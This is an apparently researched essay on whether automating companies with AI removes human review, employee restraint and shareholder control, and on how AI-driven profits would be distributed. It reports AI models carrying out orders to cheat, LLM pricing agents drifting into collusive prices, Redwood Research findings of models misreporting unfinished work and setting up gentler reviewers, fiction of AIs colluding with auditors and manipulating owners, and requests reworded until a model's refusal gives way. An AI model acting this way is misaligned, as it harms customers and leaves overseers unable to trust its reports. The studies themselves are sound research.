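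Competition would remove people from company decisions mainly by making it expensive to wait for their approval. If a retail chain's rivals change their prices every hour, waiting until tomorrow for a reviewer to approve a new price may lose the chain more money than the reviewer's wages. A chain without rivals would lose little by waiting. Better AI also makes the reviewer harder to justify because there are fewer mistakes to catch, even if each remaining mistake does just as much harm.

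Companies can also review only some decisions. Reviewing the bakery chain's 12,000 weekly price changes would cost $96,000, more than the $80,000 it earns from bread. At one error per thousand changes and $5,000 per error, reviewing them all would save only $60,000. Suppose software can pick out the riskiest tenth of the changes, and this tenth contains 80% of the errors. Reviewing those 1,200 changes would cost $9,600 and save $48,000. The chain would then keep about five reviewers instead of the 48 needed to check everything.

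Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already behave somewhat like this. The agent asks for permission to run individual commands and sometimes presents a whole plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the individual requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it even more freedom. So people seem to keep checks only when they often change the outcome.

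The 3% could also reflect reviewers who have stopped reading, since they too would reject very little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many requests that they no longer pay close attention. The paper connects this to the "irony of automation", an observation from 1983 that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operators are to step in. A reviewer who once caught every error might come to catch only half. Judging by its accounts, the company would then be right to drop the review, even though its own automation had made the review less effective.

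Reviewers also have their own interests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. In its worked example, the employer loses twice as much as the worker when a task fails, so the worker may sensibly skip checks that the employer would want. In the model, two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors can also behave completely differently, because each is better off delegating either everything or nothing. A company could therefore assign a reviewer to every decision and still get hardly any review. Making the checks easier would help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked AI's work more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

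### Who pays for the mistake

The L in the calculation covers only what the company loses. Suppose one decision in a thousand does $20,000 of harm, mostly to people outside the company. A review that costs $8 then prevents $20 of harm on average. If the courts make the company pay half of the damage, L is $10,000, so each review saves the company $10 on average and it keeps the reviewer. If they make it pay a quarter, L is $5,000, each review saves only $5, and the company drops the reviewer, leaving the victims to bear the other $15,000 each time. Liability therefore affects how long people stay in company decisions, even when the AI is equally good. A legislature could keep them there longer by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause, without passing any law about AI.

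Limited liability weakens a company's incentive to keep human review as a safeguard against rare disasters. Suppose a company has $500,000 in assets, and each decision its AI makes has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $1,000 per decision, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 because it can't lose more than its assets. It would therefore save money by dropping an $8 human review, even if that review would have prevented all $1,000 of expected harm.

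*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on human time. At some point it becomes "privately rational" for companies to use systems that nobody has checked, and output soars while people lose control over it. Having AI check the AI can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. Epoch AI's finding that models rate their own output above better human work suggests this danger is real. An AI reviewer would still cost far less than $8 a decision, so many companies will probably try one.

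### Are companies doing this yet?

American companies are adopting AI fairly quickly. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the share had reached 25.0%, and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. Older figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025 and now asks about any business function.

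*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports far wider use. In this survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, 89% said that their organisation regularly used AI. Company size helps explain the gap. The Census figure counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank, while about a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among those large organisations, the share using AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

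Profits have moved much less. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025, and 6% saw a significant benefit and credited AI with 5% or more of profit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years, and nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. These answers are from early 2026 at the latest, before the strongest current models were released.

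If AI has added little to most companies' profits, that is only weak evidence that slow adopters are losing little and that the pressure in Critch's story is still low. If every bakery uses AI to cut its costs, competition lowers the price of bread and none of them earns more, but a bakery that refused to use AI would lose money.

Few companies have cut staff because of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found AI-related job reductions at only 2% of firms, and 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more parts of the business. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said that it had. Now 39% expect a reduction within a year. They may be wrong again, but agents have improved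 a great deal since the 2025 survey.

Headcounts and adoption rates are poor measures of human judgement, because a company can stop reviewing its AI's decisions without cutting any staff, or halve its staff and still review everything that matters. In McKinsey's survey, the companies that profit most from AI were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check its output. This finding rests on only 92 respondents, and well-managed companies may be better both at profiting from AI and at setting such rules, but it still counts against the idea that human oversight is always a handicap.

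### Why people may stay

Some customers will pay more for a human decision. Suppose a review costs a bank $8 and saves it $5. If the customer would pay $4 more for a loan decision that a person has checked, the bank gains $1 by keeping the reviewer. But the bank can keep charging the extra $4 only while customers can tell whether a person really checked.

Insurance could discourage or encourage human review. If an insurer covers half of a $10,000 loss, the company has only $5,000 at stake and no reason to pay for the review. But the review also saves the insurer $5 per decision, so the insurer could take $4 off the premium for each decision a person checks, and both would gain. An insurer that can't verify the checks might refuse to cover unreviewed decisions.

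Regulation can require a human reviewer whatever the calculation shows, and it avoids the problem of the lone principled bakery because it binds competitors too. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 22 of its data protection law provides for human intervention in some automated decisions. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's score anchored on it. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions racial disparities grew. Such a law can therefore keep a person in the job without adding much independent judgement.

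In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), sceptics argue that managers also keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. A manager may like the team, or may feel more important with forty people than with four. Shareholders would call some of this waste, and a company with thin margins can't afford much of it.

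## Do people inside companies restrain the pursuit of profit?

A company that counts only profit has a reason to keep a reviewer who catches expensive mistakes, but no reason to keep an employee who refuses to do something profitable but harmful. If such refusals are common, automation will remove a safeguard that companies never budgeted for. If they are rare, automated companies will behave much like today's.

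The evidence suggests that people inside companies do restrain the pursuit of profit to some extent, mainly when someone has to carry out an obvious wrong in person. They do much less to prevent harm that is legal or that nobody has to order outright.

### The employee as a brake

Suppose rats get into the bakery chain's flour store, and head office tells the bakers to use the flour anyway. A baker can refuse, and a driver who hears about it can call a food inspector or a newspaper. The accountant could lose her licence for hiding the episode from the insurer, and the director who gave the order could go to prison. An AI system running the bakery has no licence to lose and can't go to prison. It might refuse or report the order, but only if its developer trained it to.

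*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, similarly argues that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. In business, Kulveit and colleagues warn that socially harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers. Today, an industry that many graduates won't work for has to pay its staff more, and AI would remove that extra cost.

How well employees can restrain a company depends on how many of them it needs to carry out an order. Suppose each employee has a 40% chance of carrying out a harmful order, whatever the others do. If the order needs three people, the chance that all three comply is 0.4³, or about 6%. But if it needs only one and the manager can ask five, the chance of finding someone willing is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret. If 100 people know it and each has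 a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that it gets out is about 87%. If automation leaves only five people who know, that falls to about 10%, even though each is as likely to reveal it as before.

Real employees influence one another, and companies choose whom to hire and promote, so these figures are only a guide. In practice, employees have only sometimes restrained misconduct. At Theranos, a blood-testing company, two young employees helped to expose its unreliable tests by going to regulators and the press. At Volkswagen, engineers worked on software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions only while the test lasted. The company sold about 11 million of these cars before the scheme came to light in 2015, after outside researchers had measured exhaust on the road. The prospect of prison had not deterred the two employees whom American courts later jailed.

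### Companies as machines with one goal

The science fiction writer Charlie Stross has described companies as slow AIs that pursue their own growth and treat the people inside them as replaceable parts. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued in 2017 that technology executives who fear a ruthless superintelligence are really imagining their own companies. Chiang accepted that employees can question whether a goal is worth pursuing, but he thought the market gives them little reward for doing so.

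The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could do great political damage just by speeding up the concentration of capital, even without malfunctions or villains. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that only well-funded Californian growers could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. Nobody had to do anything that a decent person would refuse to do. A grower who objected to the machine could decline to buy it, but would then have struggled to compete.

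If employees restrain companies, then wrongdoing that needs many people's cooperation should become more common as AI replaces them, even if the owners' aims stay the same. If companies already act like machines, automation will make them faster and cheaper to run but leave their conduct much the same. Each view may be right about a different kind of harm. Employees might stop a company from using the contaminated flour, since a baker would have to put it in the mixer, but they are less likely to stop it from charging $4.40 for a loaf, since few bakers would resign over forty cents.

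### Handing dishonesty to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of the first view. In its first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest player would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

Some players reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Among those who had to write down what the machine should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. Among those who chose example data to train it, about half were. The last group only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% of them were honest. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who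 delegated were nearly the same.

The dial is the setting most like an automated company, because an owner can tell an AI manager to make a profit without ever having to describe the lie. People seem to hold back partly because they are uncomfortable spelling out the wrong they want done.

Köbis and colleagues then tested whether agents refuse orders to cheat. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. People asked for about the same amount of cheating from each. Across this game and a second one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

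So people do restrain the pursuit of profit, at least when a few cents are at stake. An employee with a mortgage may find it harder to refuse, though she also risks more if she gets caught. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than the ones now running Andon Labs' shops. Newer models may refuse more often, but they won't necessarily, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings against cheating.

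A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, prevented more cheating than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A company that relied on such bans would have to anticipate each temptation and write a rule against it, and it would often earn more by leaving the rule out.

### High prices without an agreement

Human managers who want to fix prices usually have to talk to their rivals. Those conversations create witnesses and evidence, and someone on either side may refuse to take part. Pricing programs can reach high prices without them.

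Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how this can happen with a simple method called Q-learning. Two programs sell competing products and each can choose among 15 prices. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375 scores. A program usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random. It then sees its profit and updates the score for that choice:

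new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score available next period)

α controls how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight on future profits. Suppose a program cuts its price by chance. It wins customers immediately, which raises the score for cutting. But if its rival has learned to respond with cuts of its own, profits fall over the following periods, and so does the score for cutting. Eventually both programs leave their prices high, though they haven't exchanged messages and nobody told them to cooperate.

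To measure how far this goes, Calvano and colleagues compare the average profit of a firm, π, with two benchmarks. One is π_N, the profit when each firm simply does the best it can for itself in the current period. The other is π_M, the profit when the firms price like a single monopolist. The measure is

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers made them care much less about the future, with δ at 0.35, the result fell to 0.16. The high prices therefore seem to depend on the threat of later price cuts, as they would in a human cartel.

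At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years if prices change every hour, although they began raising prices much earlier. Language models are faster because their training already covers something about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, it charged even more.

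In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The agents' average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The measure is therefore (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46, or about 0.43, which means the agents captured about 43% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Their average price was about 22% above the competitive one.

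Newer studies suggest that these high prices are easier to bring down than they first appeared. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Some agents were "patient", meaning they were instructed to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
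|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Going by these figures, bread might cost a good deal more in a town with two or three bakeries that use similar software, but would cost little more in a town with five competing bakeries.

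The way a company connects the model to its business can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so prices should fall almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rival prices and set a new price every period could still keep prices high. But agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An engineer might choose between these designs to save on computing costs, without knowing that the choice affects what customers pay.

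Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, questioned whether the agents were really colluding. They copied a simulated market in the middle of a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. Of nine language models with no special training for the task, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, but it scored only 0.27 on the profit measure, and just two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Several of the other models followed crude rules, and some charged relatively more or less when the researchers merely multiplied all the money amounts by ten.

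Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from a cartel or a crude rule. But the price set by a rule should not last as long, since a rival can undercut it without starting a price war. Human managers don't reliably protect customers either. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their competitors and overestimated what they would gain. Some of the restraint on prices today may therefore come from managers' mistakes, which would disappear if better software replaced the managers.

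### Personal prices and personal wages

A company can also raise its profit by charging each customer a different price. Suppose four customers would pay at most $4.40, $4.20, $4.00 and $3.50 for a loaf that costs the bakery $3.20. With a single price, the bakery does best at $4.00, where it sells three loaves and earns $2.40. If it knew each customer's limit, it could sell all four loaves and earn $3.30. The first two customers would together pay 60 cents more, but the fourth would now get bread. A company can do the same with wages by looking for the lowest pay each worker will accept.

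In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Jerry Davis (2026), a management professor at the University of Michigan, expects AI to push both methods to their limits. He imagines an "algorithmic corporation" with no staff, which would pursue shareholder value as single-mindedly as the AI in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips. Such a company might offer a driver less after learning that he was behind on his bills, or charge a woman more for a ride to hospital because she was in labour.

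His present-day examples are less extreme. The law professor Veena Dubal found that ride-hailing drivers could get different pay for the same work. Her years of fieldwork among drivers are good evidence of how the system treats them, but can't reveal the formula that sets their pay. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, interviewed nurses who use apps to find shifts, and described one who kept lowering her rate to underbid other nurses. Because the nurses bid against each other, the app doesn't need to know anything personal about them. Volunteers who ordered the same groceries from the same shops at the same time through Instacart, a delivery company, saw different prices. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random to test demand. A company can use random tests to learn how to target people later, but the tests don't show that it is already charging each customer as much as possible.

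Human managers and engineers built all of these systems, apparently without enough objection to stop them. The examples therefore support Stross and Chiang more than the idea that employees restrain companies. Customers have sometimes restrained them more effectively. Davis recalls the backlash when the burger chain Wendy's proposed prices that critics compared to surge pricing. That kind of protest is harder to organise when each customer sees a different price on a private screen.

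### Could a model's refusals replace a conscience?

Automation could also make companies behave better. If a developer trains its model to refuse to bake with contaminated flour, every copy in every bakery should refuse. Unlike employees, the copies don't risk losing an income by refusing. A manager might find one willing person among five employees, but five copies of the model should all refuse. A coding model that refused to help cheat emissions tests might have prevented Volkswagen's scheme.

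An AI's refusal to do harmful work is an incomplete protection. A manager can reword a refused request hundreds of times in an afternoon. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. A company could also split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate copy of the AI. Companies can do this with people too, but employees talk to each other and may work out what the project is.

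The developer also has to decide what the model should refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers write rules requiring their AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Such rules would cover the flour and emissions software cases, but not a lawful price rise that hurts a poor town. Perhaps they shouldn't, because a developer whose model blocked lawful price rises would be setting policy for thousands of businesses without being elected to do so.

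The developer's control is limited, because the company chooses which model to use. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models on setting prices for a single seller with no rivals. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, and wrote in one refusal that its advice could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". The researchers continued with GPT-4, which had found the most profitable price every time. Their choice was reasonable, since even a seller without rivals has to charge something, and the refusal protected nobody. But a company whose model refused to do something harmful could switch just as easily.

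Many people might want to replace a model that refuses an order with one that obeys. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Replacing a model is also safer for the company than dismissing an employee, who might sue or talk to a journalist. The main risk is that, if the company has to keep its logs, a prosecutor could find both the refused order and the change of model that followed.

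A refusal therefore restrains a company only to the extent that its alternatives would also refuse. The company could use an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers and retrain until it stops refusing. If that model isn't good enough for the job, the company would have to go back to asking people, and between a quarter and two fifths of the people in the experiments said yes.

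## Would shareholders still control the companies they own?

In the production web, automated companies keep producing until humans die out, including the shareholders, even though an AI manager that never refuses an order should at least suit shareholders. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Critch published the story, Paul Christiano asked when such a company would start spending its resources against its owners' interests, since an AI manager that does what its owners want can work just as fast, and with just as few employees, as one that doesn't.

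His exchange with Critch suggests that owners' control depends mainly on whether an AI manager stays faithful to them when nobody checks it, and on how much it costs to make sure that it does.

### Christiano's objection

Competition may force the bakery chain to automate its buying, pricing and deliveries. Christiano accepts this but points out that competition doesn't determine who receives the profit. A faithful AI manager would pay the chain's $80,000 a week to the shareholders, or reinvest it if they preferred. If it kept the money when they asked for it, the fault would lie in the AI. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" with someone if it tries to do what that person wants. Christiano reads the production web as a story about misaligned AI.

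Owners who take money out might still lose ground to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly. Suppose that the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimates that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, her wealth is multiplied by

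10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

Her share falls by about 31%, but she becomes 6,900 times richer. An owner who reinvested only 50% would end up about 105 times richer, with about 1% of her original share. She could live very well but would have little say in how the economy developed.

### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the AI manager at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it misjudges what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop asking. The AI may warn the directors that it will then serve them less well, but they tell it to go ahead because other boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slowed down together, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and competition law makes agreements between rivals difficult.

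In this version, the owners gradually give up control without ever deciding to, through a long series of small trades of control for speed. Critch warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies to errors that compound, but a board that notices a bad pricing policy can reverse it before the next million decisions.

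Christiano replied that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a standard example of misalignment. He also asked why companies run by such AIs would outcompete companies that follow their owners' wishes. Critch suggested that the AIs might cooperate well because they all pursued a simple goal, such as more production, while people failed to agree on more complicated ones. Christiano doubted this because a manufacturer that gave its know-how to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch's closest example was two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less, but that would benefit the owners of both.

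Christiano and Critch agree that AI which abandons the shareholders is misaligned. They disagree about how much growth a company must give up to prevent this. If developers can make an AI manager faithful once, before a company starts using it, the company loses little. Suppose it grows 20% a year and loses one month of growth to the extra work. It then stays about 1.5% smaller than a rival that skips the work. But if people must keep checking the manager, and this lowers growth to 19% a year, the company is 34% smaller than the rival after fifty years. Christiano expects something like the first case unless alignment turns out to be hard, and Critch expects something like the second.

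The evidence doesn't settle this yet. In Andon Labs' simulations, one Claude model largely dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics, but a later one returned to them. A company that replaces its AI manager every few months may therefore have to pay the "one-off" cost each time.

### Ownership without control

Shareholders lost day-to-day control of many large companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44% of them as controlled by their managers, because the shares were spread among so many people that no owner could easily direct the company.

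Small shareholders have little reason to resist. Suppose a manager wastes $1 million and a shareholder owns 0.01% of the company. Stopping the waste would save her $100, so she won't spend $10,000 investigating it. If every shareholder reasons this way, nobody investigates.

This is the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided its cost into what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on proving his honesty, and the losses that remain. Owners can accept all three if delegation still earns them more than running the company themselves. Shareholders have often done well out of companies they couldn't have run themselves, so an AI manager doesn't have to be perfectly faithful either, as long as it costs them less in total than the human manager it replaces.

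A board also has to decide what the AI should pursue. A high share price is easy to measure, but it can differ from what's good for shareholders. Someone who owns equal stakes in two bakery chains gains nothing when one takes a dollar of profit from the other. A shareholder who lives beside a company's factory may lose more from its smoke than she gains in dividends. Human managers already face these conflicts, but an AI manager might pursue the share price more thoroughly.

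### When the manager is an AI

An AI manager doesn't need a yacht, and it gives the board some new ways to supervise it.

| What the board does | With a human manager | With an AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the candidate | Interviews and references | Hundreds of trial runs, which the AI may recognise as tests |
| Looks for misconduct | Sees some emails and accounts | Can keep a full record, but nobody has time to read it all |
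| Gives it a reason to be loyal | Pay, shares and reputation | Depends mostly on the developer's training |
| Replaces it | Often takes months | Could take a day, if another system can use the company's records |

Testing has limits even if the AI can't tell a test from real work. Suppose the board gives it 500 chances to hide a loss. An AI that hides 0.6% of such losses would still have about a 5% chance of reporting all 500 honestly. If the job then gave it 1,000 such chances a week, it would hide about six losses a week. No human candidate would sit through 500 tests, but a human manager also makes far fewer decisions.

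The board would also rely on the AI's account of its own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives reasons to distrust such accounts. On long and difficult tasks, models skipped the hard parts, played down problems and reported that they had finished. Some cheated without making it clear. But when asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, models typically admitted that they hadn't. So a board could ask specific questions instead of reading a general report.

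These observations come mostly from one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks near the limit of what the models could do. Newer models may be better. In April 2026, Redwood Research estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar behaviour to continue on work that even experts struggle to judge. Setting a company's long-term strategy, which boards are supposed to oversee, is work of that kind.

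### Losing control without a rebellion

A board can judge its AI's results even if it can't judge the AI's reasoning. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a piece of fiction by Christiano, explores where this might lead. In the story, chief executives sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. One factory's AI colludes with the auditors and reports excellent quarterly results without the revenue to match. People respond by penalising AI systems whenever someone later corrects an audit, and by adding cameras, sensors and auditors who check the auditors.

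This works for a time, but the AI systems are learning to prevent reports of problems, which isn't quite the same as preventing problems. Eventually people can't tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI. Sceptical AI auditors always find something wrong but can't explain it in a way people understand. Christiano wrote the story to be worse than the future he expected, with alignment harder to achieve. The story is also less convincing for some businesses than for others. Anyone can count the sacks in a bakery's flour store, but few people could check the reasoning behind an AI trading firm's investments.

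Owners could also lose control of what their profits achieve. Christiano's earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) describes investors who try to use their growing profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. A shareholder might pay to make bread cheaper in a town where the mill had closed and receive favourable reports, without learning that the shops had made the loaves smaller. She would still have her wealth, but it would no longer get her what she wanted.

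Markets could discourage a board from using the control it still has. 80,000 Hours imagines a company's share price falling after its board rejects its AI's better strategy, which could happen even if investors are rational. Suppose the AI has been right in nine out of ten disagreements with the board, and the right strategy is worth $10 million more than the wrong one. Overruling the AI then costs $8 million on average (0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $10 million). The company's market value could fall by that much on the day of the announcement, before anyone knows who is right this time.

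The fall matters most to shareholders who want to sell, and to directors who fear a takeover or losing their seats. A founder with most of the votes could ignore it. The board's reason for disagreeing also matters. An AI may be better than the directors at predicting bread sales, but it has no special authority on whether the shareholders would give up some profit to keep bread cheap.

Directors could ask a second AI to audit the first. Suppose one AI auditor misses 10% of false reports. Two auditors whose mistakes were independent would miss only 1%. But if 8% of false reports get past every copy of the model, a hundred copies would still miss that 8%. The auditor may also depend on information from the manager. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted misleading write-ups even when instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Models that set up their own reviewers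 sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. An auditor from another developer, with figures taken directly from the bank, would probably catch more.

If the law allowed a company to have no human owner, its AI would have no shareholders to serve. Shareholders could also gradually lose control of companies they still owned. If AI chose a pension fund's shares, cast the fund's votes and audited the companies it invested in, perhaps no person would judge how well those companies were managed. Savers could still move their money to another fund, but they would have little besides returns on which to base that choice.

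### An imagined history

*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes how human directors could come to matter little, as one possible path and not as a prediction. In its 2041, every country except two small ones still requires human boards. Many also required human officers until recently, and several still do. But these directors and officers increasingly let AI do their work. AI also proposes and builds most new companies, though nearly all of them are still under human control, at least in theory.

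No catastrophe has followed, and automated companies cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the companies they replaced did. Some governments encourage a variety of management software. Elsewhere, nearly every company uses much the same system, and researchers worry that a single event could make them all fail at once.

Illegal conduct remains common in the story. After scandals in 2036, America and the European Union make the suppliers of management software liable for helping companies break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work. Small suppliers offer weaker software without limits, and some companies use it for tasks where a lack of scruples helps. When a customer gets caught, its small supplier goes bankrupt, but the business is still worth the risk for the supplier's owners.

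The owners of those suppliers seem to be getting what they want. The history doesn't describe any shareholders trying to make a company less profitable, so it leaves open whether they could. A legal requirement for human directors wouldn't settle that question either, since a director can sign whatever the AI gives her.

### What owners would need

To keep control, owners would above all need to be able to replace the AI manager without ruining the company. They could practise by temporarily handing the business to another developer's model. A bakery chain might do this for one week each year to find out whether anyone but the usual manager can understand its records. A board that has never tried this may discover during a crisis that it can't replace its AI manager.

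They would also need information that doesn't pass through the manager, such as statements sent directly by the bank and a person's occasional count of the flour. People somewhere behind the funds and holding companies would have to hold votes they could use. The company would also need enough spare profit to survive a decision that costs money. Otherwise, its owners could choose a manager but not much else.

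Shareholders have selfish reasons to insist on all this, and if it costs little, they can do so without their rivals' agreement. Christiano's argument therefore looks stronger for ordinary businesses whose work people can still inspect. Critch's worry is more serious for companies whose work only another AI can judge, especially if they lose business whenever they stop to check.

If shareholders kept control, their companies would not displace them, but the chain's customers and neighbours would be no safer. An AI manager that obeyed the shareholders would charge $4.40 for a loaf if they wanted the profit. Owners who can easily replace a disobedient manager can just as easily replace one for refusing to harm somebody else.

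## Would wealth and control stay with those who hold them now?

If AI managers obey the shareholders, the profits of automated companies go to whoever owns the shares. In the United States, a small part of the population owns most of them. If wages shrank, this group would receive a larger proportion of total income, and everyone else would lose the usual means of joining it. Taxes could undo much of this. New companies could also displace old ones, although the same investors often own both.

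### Who gets the income when wages shrink

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. A group's share of all income is therefore

share of wages × labour share + share of capital income × (1 − labour share)

The U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Income by Source* (2024) estimates that in 2025 the top tenth of American families by income would receive 38.2% of labour income and 78.3% of capital income, before subtracting losses. If labour income made up 60% of all income, these families would receive 0.382 × 0.6 + 0.783 × 0.4, or about 54%, of the total. The table repeats the calculation for lower labour shares and for two other groups.

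| Labour share | Top tenth | Top thousandth | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 23% | 6% |
| 0% | 78% | 32% | 3% |

Total income would have to grow nearly fourfold for the bottom half to earn as much as before. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, as in Christiano's example, these families would be about 2,600 times richer despite their smaller share. The calculation shows a large fall in their share of income, but whether they would end up poorer depends on how much the economy grows.

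The 78% is probably too low for a world without wages. The Treasury ranks families by their income today, so its top tenth includes surgeons with high salaries and modest savings. Without wages, people who own more capital would take their places.

What people own also matters. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Better robots might make a company more productive, but they don't do the same for a cheap house. The wealthiest tenth of American households own 93% of all household-held public shares, and the bottom half own 1%.

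Estimates of today's labour share differ widely. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 53%, while DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation think tank, put it at 68.3% in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*. They leave out depreciation and some taxes because neither reaches an investor. The formula gives the top tenth 57% of income with the first figure and 51% with the second. The Treasury's own total for the group is lower, at 45.7%, partly because it includes government benefits and omits most gains on unsold shares.

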